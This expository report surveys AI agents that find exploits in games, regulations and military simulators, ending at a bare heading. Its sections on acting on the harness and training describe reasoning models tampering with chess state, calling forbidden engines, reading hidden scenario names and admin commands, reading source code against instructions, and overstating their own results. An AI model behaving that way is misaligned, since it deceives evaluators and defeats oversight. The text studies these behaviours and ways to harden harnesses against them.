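In the 1997 five-in-a-row tournament, evolutionary search scored many random variations and came across the trick of playing a very distant square. A language-model agent could read that the board has no edge, guess that some opponents store the whole board in memory and would crash on a distant move, and play one to find out. If the opponent doesn't crash, the agent has lost one game and can try another guess.

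With a code shell, the agent might also open the file that stores the board and add five marks in a row. We would learn that the organizers had left the file unprotected, but nothing about the game or the opposing programs.

### Learning a game in a few tries

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 games whose rules players have to work out for themselves, with a limited number of lives and steps. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt. *Schema* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games using two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and returns the results of its actions. With a basic harness, Astra won 11 games at medium reasoning effort and 19 at maximum. With a harness that had Astra write its guesses about the rules as a program, it won 19 at medium effort and all 21 at maximum, and lost fewer lives.

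This ability is recent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists scores on a set of unfamiliar games, where an agent scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78, GPT-6 Astra 62.71 and Claude Fable 5.2 81.17.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had language models write game-playing programs. Each agent received a description of a game, a raw interface and an empty file, and ran its own experiments. The finished program played unseen test games without help from the model. One game was an unpublished roguelike, a game with randomly generated levels. GPT-6 Astra's programs won 470 of 480 test games. Programs that models wrote in a single attempt, without first playing the game, won at most 27 percent on average.

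Some of the agents' work resembled debugging. In one *Civilization* session, five newly built groups of settlers vanished one after another. The agent blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, which didn't help. Then a line in the game's log showed that the settlers were disbanding for lack of food. The agent changed its building rule and replayed the same starting position to check that new settlers survived. A reinforcement learning agent can't read the log, so it would have had to find the solution by trial and error. Even so, the finished program won only 2 of its 16 test games.

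Programs like these could also make balance tests cheaper, because once a model has written a strategy as code, the code can play thousands of games without running the model again.

### Acting on the software around the game

In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, had language models play chess against a much stronger opponent. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, altered the stored state of the game when they were losing. According to the summary of the study in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the reasoning model o3 hacked the chess environment in 88 percent of runs, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers nudged them.

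*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on chess and Go. The agent plays against another model from a favorable starting position, and a configuration file shows how to reach a game engine that could choose the agent's moves. Calling the engine counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in 100%.

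These cheating rates depend heavily on the instructions and on the harness, the software that runs the model, so a single rate means little without those details. An earlier chess test by Dean Valentine asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which could suggest that an engine's help was acceptable. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their chess ability against other players. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50 percent of board games with its maker's harness and 94 percent with a general one, while the same switch lowered Kimi K3's rate from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

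Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) came across the same behavior by accident in *CausalGame*. In their game, an agent designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts. The agent can fly up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, then submits one design for a fleet of 1,000.

The game penalizes agents that confuse correlation with cause. In one scenario, a working antenna helps the enemy detect a drone, so most surviving drones have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the drones easier to find. The best of 30 models averaged 68.0 percent survival, compared with a calculated optimum of 78 to 85 percent, depending on the scenario.

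In early runs, some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had a code shell, often listed the simulator's commands and called administrative ones that returned the true settings. In several sessions it also read the scenario's internal name, and from one name alone it concluded that conditions would change between the test flights and the final mission.

Thirteen models repeated the hidden name in their reports, in 20 to 62 percent of trials. On those trials, access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points. GLM-5.1's survival rate rose from 66 to 94 percent, which is a good reason to inspect the harness because no honest design should score above the calculated optimum. The researchers then hid the name, blocked the administrative commands and used only results from the repaired version in their main comparison.

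### Does training encourage specification gaming?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the checking program looks only at the answers' format. Inventing a summary for the empty file without mentioning the problem counts as gaming. In another, a salesperson can reach a quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two others use programming problems with a test that expects a wrong answer, so a program must give that answer to pass every test.

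The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. These increases are relative, so a 50 percent increase could mean going from 20 percent of runs to 30 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the three settings the researchers count as coding tasks, which include the article summaries, and 43 percent in the other five. Much of this reasoning training uses programming problems with automatic checks, which may explain the difference.

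Part of the increase may come from models becoming more able to game the settings, not more willing. Before the training, some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three.

Telling models not to use a specific trick reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. But the person writing that instruction has to know the trick in advance, and testers use agents to find tricks they don't already know.

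The models in this study are older than current ones, and newer models do not always game their tasks more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 committed violations on 1.92 percent of tasks in one programming benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 68.27 percent. The rate stopped rising with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Searching regulations for loopholes

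A language model can also learn by reinforcement, with written plans in place of moves. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used this method to search 72 simulated regulations for loopholes. Of these, 32 were based on real rules as they stood before known loopholes were closed. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those planted cases into invented worlds.

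The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, saw the rules and how the simulation would score an outcome. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes a group of plans for getting a high score.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and scores the result.
3. A plan that breaks an existing patch, meaning a rule added to close a loophole, gets a reward of 0. Any other plan gets R = η + q. Here η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank in its group.
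4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. A language model writes a patch for each successful loophole and adds it to the rules.

The patches push the model toward new loopholes, much as RAID's list of excluded strategies pushed the hockey attackers toward new shots.

The model's plans matched 61.25 percent of the historical patches, averaged over the 32 regulations. A match means that a plan exploited the weakness the real patch closed. Of the plans the search collected, 90.85 percent matched at least one patch. Gemini 3 Flash identified the matches. To check its accuracy, two people labeled 100 pairs of plans and patches, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini's labels agreed with the final human labels on 93 pairs.

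One plan can match many patches, so the headline figure doesn't count separate discoveries by the model. In an airline example, one plan matched nine of the ten historical patches. The plan was to book a cheap connecting flight and get off early, carry only hand luggage, and leave out frequent flyer numbers. Across the 32 regulations, the first plan alone matched 44.37 percent of patches on average. A broad plan can therefore score well even if nobody has shown that each of its tricks works.

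### Language models as game testers

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models directly with reinforcement learning. It used 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games, one for PCs and one for phones, with faults the developers already knew about.

The TITAN system turns the state of the game into a short description, such as "low health," and suggests about five sensible actions. GPT-4o then chooses one. After 20 actions without progress, the system asks the model what might have gone wrong and whether a bug could be the cause. ReAct uses the same model without these aids. Wuji combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search and rewards agents for finishing tasks and reaching new states.

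| Tester | Tasks completed (%) | Bugs, PC game | Bugs, phone game | Minutes, PC game | Minutes, phone game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 95 | 9 | 6 | 704 | 63 |
| ReAct | 83 | 5 | 2 or 5 | 649 | 114 |
| Wuji | 82 | 5 | 4 or 2 | 777 | 102 |
| Professional testers | 100 | 2 | 3 or 1 | 1,138 | 100 |

The paper gives two counts for three of the testers in the phone game, but TITAN comes first by either count. TITAN also found four bugs that the developers had not known about. In one, a quest to defeat six enemies sometimes ended after five. In another, the game froze when a player used an item through an on-screen button, but not through the inventory menu. Wuji always used the menu, so it never triggered the freeze.

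The comparison may be unfair to reinforcement learning, because Wuji had at most 60 minutes per task, while some of the hockey attackers trained for more than two hours. The professional testers had not worked on these two games before. TITAN had a false alarm rate of 30 percent, so people still had to check its reports.

In Maniar and Banatt's tests, newer models raised fewer false alarms. GPT-6 Astra found 31 of the 48 planted faults, plus 11 that nobody had planted, and made no false reports. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the four models, found 21 of the planted faults, and 3 of its 36 reports were false.

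Maniar and Banatt report the cost of playing through their game, but not of hunting for bugs in it. The median playthrough cost $0.49 with the cheapest model and $13.60 with Astra. If each of Astra's 96 bug-hunting trials had cost as much as its median playthrough, the total would have been about $1,300, or $42 per planted fault found. The actual cost could be lower, because each trial covers only part of the game, or higher, because Astra used more reasoning effort when hunting for bugs.

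Language models have an advantage when recognizing a fault requires knowing what should happen. If a quest completes after five kills when its instructions require more, a reinforcement learning agent collects its reward and carries on, unless a programmer has written a check for that case. A language model can compare the result with the instructions and report the difference.

Reinforcement learning is better suited to exploits that depend on precise movement. Maniar and Banatt's tester uses commands such as "talk to this character," and software in the game handles the walking. The tester can find a broken quest this way, but it could not discover how to move a hockey stick past a goalie. Their benchmark playthroughs also made the player invincible, so they did not test whether combat was fair.

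### Recall or discovery?

A language model may report an exploit because its training data included a description of it. Players publish tricks for popular games within days, and those pages can end up in the training data. If the trick works in a studio's game, it is still worth fixing. But a model that mostly recalls published tricks will do much worse on an unreleased game, because none have been published for it.

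The regulation study shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. The same number of plans sampled from the untrained model, without any patches, matched 53.75 percent of the historical patches, compared with 61.25 percent after training. Much of the result therefore came from what the model could already write. In a case about drug patents, the model's first patches followed the order of real reforms from 2003 and 2013. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the search retraces history, but a model that had read about the reforms could produce the same order.

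The invented worlds are a better test because they correspond to no real law. The trained model still matched 52.10 percent of the patches there, so it was not relying only on recall of particular laws. But sampling from the untrained model matched 60.60 percent, so training on these cases gave no advantage over plain sampling. The planted loopholes also follow familiar patterns, and general knowledge of how people evade rules would help.

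The most direct control is a game that no model can have read about. Maniar and Banatt used an unpublished role-playing game, and Huang and Xiao used a roguelike that had never been made public. *Abstraction Agent* (2026), which has language models turn written rules into a form computers can calculate with, includes an original game for the same reason. A game is no longer a reliable control once it is public, so Battleday and colleagues keep 49 of their 70 games private.

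A studio with a published game can ask the model to list exploits before giving it access to the game, then count only the exploits it finds that were not on the list. The studio can also change the rule that a famous exploit depends on. If the agent still reports the exploit, it is probably repeating what it has read.

### When the judge is wrong

Many of these studies use one language model to judge another's findings. If real exploits are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can accept mostly false reports. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 possible exploits, of which 50 are real, and the judge misclassifies 7 percent of the real ones and 7 percent of the false ones. It accepts about 47 real exploits and 67 false ones, so 59 percent of the accepted reports are false. The regulation study checked its judge on equal numbers of matches and non-matches, which does not reveal this problem.

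Giving the judge more evidence helps. Maniar and Banatt's judge had a full record of the agent's actions as well as the code and the list of planted faults. It counted a report only if the record supported it, even when the fault described in the report existed.

An agent's own account of its results is a poor substitute for a judge. In 39 *CausalGame* sessions, agents announced success with designs that fell clearly short of the target. One agent expected more than 75 percent survival, but its design reached only 50.1 percent. Huang and Xiao checked 21 final claims and found that 18 were higher than the program's score on unseen games.

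The best way to check an exploit in a game is to run it again from a fresh start and measure what the player gains. An exploit that depends on chance needs many runs, as the unreliable scoring trick in *Q\*bert* did. Loopholes in regulations can't be tested this way, because the only way to confirm one is to use it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their model's output as hypotheses for legal experts to check.

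### Faults in the test harness

An agent may also find a real fault that is in its harness rather than in the game. Suppose a harness lets an agent talk to a character through a locked door because the command checks only the distance between them. The agent finishes the quest without the key and reports an exploit, but a player using a controller can't do the same. Maniar and Banatt exclude failures that come only from the agent's tools.

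Faults in the test harness can also inflate an agent's score. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes a perfect run that its developer declared invalid because the game's source code had leaked to the agent. In Huang and Xiao's study, agents read the roguelike's source code in 30 of 292 trials despite instructions discouraging it, but they gained no measurable advantage in those trials.

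To prevent this, developers can keep the game's state and settings on a separate machine that accepts only legal moves. They can also remove revealing names and administrative commands, as Chen and colleagues did, and record every command to see how the agent got its result. Instructions alone are less reliable. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" to a task can reduce cheating but does not eliminate it.

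Before developers fix an exploit, a tester should repeat it through the controls that players use. If it works there too, the fault is in the game. If it works only through the agent's tools, the developers need to repair the harness.

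## When does a strategy found in a simulator work outside it?

A strategy works outside a simulator if it depends only on things the simulator gets right. Libratus's huge bets work at a real poker table because the program played by the real rules. The hide-and-seek agents' trick of forcing ramps out of the arena depended on faulty physics, so it would fail with real ramps.

If a simulated fighter jet keeps winning with a strange turn, the turn may be a good tactic that pilots have overlooked, or the simulator may underestimate how much speed a jet loses in such a turn. An agent can't tell these cases apart, because its reward comes from the simulator.

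### Why a harder search makes this worse

Suppose an agent tries 10,000 strategies that would each win 50 percent of real fights. The simulator's estimate of each win rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the search picks the strategy with the highest estimate. The largest of 10,000 such errors is on average 3.85 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen strategy will appear to win about 69 percent of fights, 19 points more than it would win outside the simulator.

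With 100 strategies, the overestimate would be about 13 points, and with a million, about 24. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Choosing the highest estimate is enough to produce it, even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

Playing more games in the simulator doesn't help show whether a strategy works outside it, because the simulator's error about the strategy is the same in every game. Fresh games with the same software would reveal a different problem, which is that some versions of a game looked balanced by luck when only a small number of games were played.

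The figure of 19 points assumes that the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the expected overestimate is

5 · √(1 − ρ) · 3.85.

With ρ = 0.5 it falls to about 14 points, and with ρ = 0.9 to about 6. Error shared by all strategies shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which strategy the search picks, though it can still make all the estimates wrong.

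An error in a simulator tends to affect similar strategies in the same way. If a simulator overestimates how well head-on attacks work, for example, it will overrate hundreds of variations on them. A search that returns many similar winning strategies may therefore have found the same error many times.

The overestimate also shrinks when some strategies really are better than others, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper. Suppose the true win rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points around 50 percent. The best-looking of 10,000 strategies will then appear to win about 77 percent of fights but really win about 64 percent, which is still well above average.

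Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates, which they call "disciplined skepticism." In the simplest version, the adjusted estimate is

average + w · (estimate − average), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true win rates and σ is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors. If both are 5 points, w is 1/2, so when the average win rate is 50 percent, a strategy that wins 70 percent of simulated fights gets an adjusted estimate of 60 percent. If all the strategies are equally good, w is 0 and every adjusted estimate equals the average. But σ is usually unknown, because measuring it requires comparing the simulator with the real thing.

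A learning agent can make matters worse than this calculation suggests, because it doesn't pick strategies at random. Once an error in the simulator earns it some reward, training pushes it to exploit that error more fully. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls the resulting overestimate of performance "simulation optimization bias" and warns that policies that exploit these errors can damage a real robot.

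### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighter jets against each other and then against a human pilot. Javorsek, who managed Gamebreaker, also managed the program behind the contest. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest and built the simulation.

The simulator represented flight in much more detail than it represented shooting. An open-source program called JSBSim calculated how the F-16 would move in response to the stick, rudder and throttle. But the jets had no guns to fire. As Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, a jet did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within a narrow cone extending from its nose. The damage per second was

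(3000 − d)/2500,

where d is the distance in feet. An opponent 500 feet away took damage at a rate of 1, and one 1,750 feet away at half that rate. The agents also received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the errors that real sensors make.

Heron Systems, a small company, built the winning agent, Falco. It trained for about five weeks in billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. Falco usually flew straight at its opponent, keeping its opponent in the cone, and turned away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

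Falco then beat an experienced F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. An agent that wins 55 percent of fights would win five in a row about 5 percent of the time, so the score alone doesn't prove that Falco was much better. But a US Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, also counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger.

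#### Insight or artifact?

Pilots rarely practice head-on gun attacks. To prevent collisions, training rules require jets to stay 500 feet apart and forbid shots from nearly straight ahead. The AI, Falco, had no such rules, so it may have discovered a tactic that pilots had neglected for reasons that don't apply in war. Banger said that his training made him uncomfortable with these attacks and that the AI exploited this. The Navy commander estimated that a pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds to aim, shoot and avoid the other jet, and he was impressed that Falco managed it repeatedly.

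One reason to think Falco's wins were an artifact, meaning a result of an error in the model, is that the simulator didn't model a real gun. Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week, in *DARPA*, that in many fights against Lockheed Martin's agent, both jets were pointing at and damaging each other. Falco won because it kept its opponent in the cone slightly longer. With real guns, a few early hits might disable either jet, and a small advantage in aiming time might not decide the fight. The simulator also left out the debris from a destroyed jet, which can destroy an attacker that flies through it.

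Falco's precise aim also depended on exact information. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* argues that no agent in a real jet could know its opponent's position so well. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory's own account, also lists perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, also learned to attack head-on and also beat an F-16 instructor pilot 5–0. The tactic is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of Heron's training. But both agents learned in the same simulator, so they could have exploited the same error in it.

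The result was probably partly insight and partly an artifact of the simulation. Fast, accurate aiming should carry over to a real jet that has good enough information about its opponent. Passing within 100 feet of an opponent is a poor tactic for a jet with a pilot inside, though it might suit a cheap uncrewed one. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot. Whether the tactic works therefore depends on which aircraft the simulation represents and how willing its owner is to lose it.

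Falco's advantage over pilots who avoid head-on attacks is also real, but it might not last. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger survived longer each round as he adapted.

### What the later flights changed

Since 2022, the US Air Force and its partners have put AI agents in control of real jets, with pilots aboard who can take over. The tests gradually replaced parts of the simulation with real equipment.

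| Tests | What was real | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | The jet | A real opponent |
| X-62A, September 2023 | The jet and a human-flown F-16 as its opponent | Finding the opponent with the jet's own sensors |
| Have Remy, fall 2025 | The jet | A real missile to evade |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | The jet, its targets and an infrared sensor | A close-range dogfight |

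The X-62A is an F-16 modified for research. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the X-62A's first AI flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights. The X-62A then flew mock dogfights against a human-flown F-16, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other nose to nose. The Air Force has not disclosed who won.

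These dogfights showed that agents trained in simulation could maneuver a real jet safely near another one. The dogfights did not settle the argument about Falco's tactic, because the agents could not repeat Falco's closest passes. The agents obeyed the training rules, and Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that the jets had to stay at least 1,000 feet apart.

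Shield AI reports that in early flights, pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance, and after engineers added this to its training, the agent flew more precisely and safely. At least some of the aggression it had learned in simulation was therefore a disadvantage in real flight.

Engineers also had to teach the agents not to break the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* quotes the program's manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the simulations had no rules against overloading the jet's structure. But the magazine reported in 2020 that Falco stayed within the G-forces an F-16 can withstand. The two statements may refer to different simulations or to different kinds of structural limit.

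The objection about perfect information still applies, though less strongly than before. In the 2023 dogfights, the F-16 transmitted its position to the X-62A, which an enemy would not do. Hefron told reporters that this data, unlike the simulator's, contained some noise, according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find other aircraft and made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Tracking a target is easier in an intercept than in a dogfight, where a target turning at close range can easily leave the sensor's view.

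Have Remy, a project by the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, tested whether agents could evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that one agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, which made the crew float out of their seats. Participants agreed that the agents' flying skills had transferred to the real jet. But the missile existed only in software, so the flight showed that an F-16 can perform this maneuver without testing whether the maneuver would evade a real missile.

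By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. AI agents had also begun to fly modified F-16s from the ordinary fleet. DARPA next aims to have AI fight aircraft that are too far away to see, but its program manager says "many hard questions remain" about this kind of combat (DARPA, 2026).

### Checking a surprising strategy

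Flight tests are expensive, so it makes sense to reject as many artifacts as possible beforehand.

#### Replay with different settings

The easiest check is to replay the strategy in the same simulator with slightly different settings. For Falco's head-on attack, a researcher could narrow the cone, delay information about the opponent by a fifth of a second, or count a near-collision as a loss for both sides. If the attack wins 80 percent of fights under the original settings and 50 percent after a small change, it depends on a value that the researcher needs to measure more accurately. A few hundred fights per setting are enough to detect a drop that large.

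Even tiny differences between machines can change whether a strategy works. Pope and colleagues found that their agent's calculations differed by about one part in a million between two types of graphics processor. Because the agent acted 50 times per simulated second, the differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. They solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places. One recorded win is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is reliable, and a researcher should check the win rate over many slightly different fights.

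A drop in the win rate may only mean that the agent needs retraining, as it would after any rule change. Replays can also vary only what the simulator includes, so no setting would have revealed the danger of debris, which was not simulated.

#### Randomize the simulator during training

Robotics researchers often vary the simulator's settings during training, which they call domain randomization. The agent trains in many versions of the simulator, each with different values for properties like mass and friction, and tries to maximize its average reward across them.

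Suppose strategy A wins 95 percent of fights in the standard simulator but 40 percent in each of four other versions, while strategy B wins 65 percent in all five. An agent trained only in the standard version would choose A. A averages 51 percent across the five versions, so an agent trained in all of them would choose B.

An agent trained in many versions of a simulator can still exploit errors that all the versions share, or happen to fit the particular versions it trained in. Muratore and colleagues estimate a policy's shortfall by measuring how much better another policy could do in a sample of versions, and use the estimate to decide when to stop training. They prove that this estimate, which is too high on average, falls as the number of versions grows. Their policies worked without further training on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole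 on a moving cart.

Randomization works best if the real system lies within the range of the simulated ones. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes how to adjust that range by repeatedly training a policy, trying it on the real robot, and using the result to choose new ranges. Have Remy also used randomized training, followed by tests in increasingly detailed simulators.

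Randomizing a simulator's settings during training can cause an agent to miss real exploits. A weakness may exist only at the true value of some setting, and an agent trained across a wide range of values will ignore it. It may be better to search in the standard simulator first and vary the settings afterward.

#### Try a second simulator

A second simulator can expose errors that changing the first one's settings would not reveal, if different people built it from different assumptions. In the example with 10,000 equally good strategies, the top-scoring strategy appeared to win 69 percent of fights. In a second simulator with independent errors, it would win 50 percent on average, which is its true rate. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would still win about 60 percent on average in the second.

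Simulators often share errors because their developers used the same code or the same estimate of a weapon's range. A second simulator used to check a strategy has to be kept out of the search for it. If the agent trains in both, it will look for strategies that exploit the errors they share.

#### Ask an expert why it works

An expert can examine the chain of events that leads to a win and identify which steps the simulator might model incorrectly. The Navy commander did this informally for Falco, attributing its success to accurate head-on shooting, efficient use of energy and the ability to keep turning at nine times the force of gravity, which quickly exhausts a human pilot. These advantages depend on different parts of the simulator, so one could be real even if another is an artifact.

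Experts can reject a good strategy because it looks wrong, as many Go players would have done with AlphaGo's Move 37. Asking an expert which of the simulator's assumptions is false is therefore more useful than asking whether the strategy looks sensible, because other people can check the answer. If there is only one simulator, expert review should come first, because a few days of an expert's time cost much less than building a second one.

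#### Test it physically

Only a physical trial can reveal an effect that nobody thought to model or mention. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Fortune (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until you actually fly.

Real-world trials are usually too few to measure a win rate. If a strategy succeeds 80 percent of the time, even 27 independent trials would leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Such trials are better suited to testing one doubtful assumption. For example, engineers could check Falco's attack without flying two jets at each other by measuring how accurately a jet's sensors track an approaching aircraft at a safe distance, then firing a real gun at an uncrewed target.

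### What to do with an artifact

A strategy that fails these checks is still useful because it shows where the simulator needs repair. Falco's near-collisions point to the simulator's missing debris and crude gun model. An engineer who reviewed the code without seeing the fights might have considered both acceptable simplifications.

A simulator error that an agent exposes may also have distorted other results. If planners used the same simulator to compare two guns, for example, they should rerun the comparison after the repair. Real flights can supply data for such repairs. Fortune reports that the X-62A's developers feed its flight data back into the simulator, where the agents train further.

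After each repair, the team has to run the search again, and it may find another error, as the physicists studying carbon atoms discovered. A team with limited time can first fix the errors that change its decision. If fixing an error lowers a strategy's win rate from 80 percent to 75, the strategy may still be worth a test flight, but if the rate drops to 50, the team can skip the flight and save its cost.

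## What does exploit-finding mean for military simulation?

Armed forces use simulations for several purposes, and the value of an exploit depends on the purpose. Suppose an agent commanding the attacking side in a simulated naval battle sends a hundred cheap drones ahead of its missiles. The defending ship fires all its interceptors at the drones, and the missiles then sink it. If a real crew would do the same, the agent has found a weakness in the ship. But if a real crew would shoot at the drones with guns, and the simulated ship uses its interceptors only because a programmer set it to fire them at anything that approaches, the agent has found a fault in the simulator.

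### Four uses

An engineer testing the simulator hopes to find faults like this one. The replay shows which rule to correct, and the mistake harms nobody outside the laboratory. But the engineer might change a rule that was already accurate. If real crews do waste interceptors on drones and the engineer rewrites the rule so that simulated crews don't, the simulator will hide a real weakness from everyone who uses it later.

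An agent can also play the enemy in a training exercise, where officers benefit from facing tactics they have never practiced against. If a drone attack works only because of a rule the programmer wrote, the officers may learn to guard against a threat that doesn't exist. An instructor can usually correct this easily by reviewing the game with them afterward.

Planners can ask an agent for courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. An exploit that also works in a real battle might win it with few losses, though perhaps only once, because the enemy will respond. A plan that relies on a fault in the simulator can lose the battle. Even a plan that exploits no such fault may work against only one opponent. The ring attack beat KataGo but lost to novices, and a plan that an agent has tuned against one simulated commander may fail against another.

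Finally, an agent can help judge which new capability would matter most, which was DARPA's purpose in Gamebreaker. If better guns raise the defending ship's win rate by 20 percentage points and extra interceptors raise it by 3, the guns look like the better purchase. A false result does the most harm here, because a navy needs years to develop a weapon, keeps it for decades, and may never fight the battle that would reveal the error. The comparison also favors the option whose benefit the simulator overstates most, because of the optimizer's curse.

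An engineer can therefore act on a single strange replay, while a navy choosing between guns and interceptors needs evidence from outside the simulator.

### From games to war

Using these methods to look for decisive weapons or tactics assumes an argument along these lines:

1. Strategy games share the features of armed conflict that decide who wins.
2. Agents can find the changes that tip a strategy game.
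3. The methods they use depend only on those shared features.
4. The same methods will therefore find what tips a conflict.

The first premise is partly true, since opponents in both games and wars have limited resources, hide their forces and adapt to each other. But games restrict what a player can do. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* quotes the DARPA program manager Aaron Kofford, who calls chess "well-bounded" because each player has a short, clearly defined list of moves. A commander has no such list, so somebody has to choose which options to put in the simulation. If nobody includes persuading a neighboring country to close its airspace, no search will find it. The premise is most plausible for contests that physics largely decides, such as a missile against a ship, and least plausible for a whole campaign.

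The balance studies described earlier support the second premise for small games, but there is little public evidence for large ones. Even Gamebreaker's most detailed public study covers only one small *StarCraft II* battle.

The third premise is the weakest. The methods need thousands of games under the same rules and a program that determines the winner. In war, either side can change the rules by finding an ally or using a weapon it had promised not to use, and the two sides may disagree about who won.

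An adversary's aims may also be unknown. Suppose Blue wants Red to leave an island but doesn't know whether Red values the island or its own fleet more. Plan A, which threatens the fleet, succeeds 80 percent of the time if Red values the fleet more and 20 percent if it values the island more. Plan B succeeds 55 percent of the time either way. Plan A is better only if the probability that Red values the fleet more is above about 58 percent.

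The simulator can't supply that probability, because a programmer has already decided what the simulated Red wants. If the programmer chose the fleet, the agent will recommend plan A no matter how many battles it fights. Running the search under both assumptions would at least show planners that the choice of plan depends on Red's aims, which they could then ask intelligence analysts about. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that require human insight.

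*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes wargames in which language models led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the countries held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. The researchers played each version only a few times, but in those games a sentence about Red's aims had more effect than new weapons.

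The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the methods can find what changes the outcome of a simulated conflict. People must then check whether the simulation is right about that point.

### What military programs are building

#### COMBAT

DARPA's COMBAT program set out to make the enemy in Army wargames less predictable. According to DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023), a summary from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the people who play the enemy rely on long-established tactics. COMBAT would develop software that models the behavior of an enemy brigade, adapts to what US forces do, and proposes several feasible plans with reasons for them. The April 2023 summary describes aims rather than results.

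The program would also investigate how an enemy's tactics might evolve in response to American ones. This resembles policy-space response oracles, in which each side's new policy is trained against the other side's existing policies. Using the results as a forecast means assuming that a real enemy would find the same responses. An enemy that has different equipment or misreads what US forces are doing might respond differently.

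#### SCEPTER

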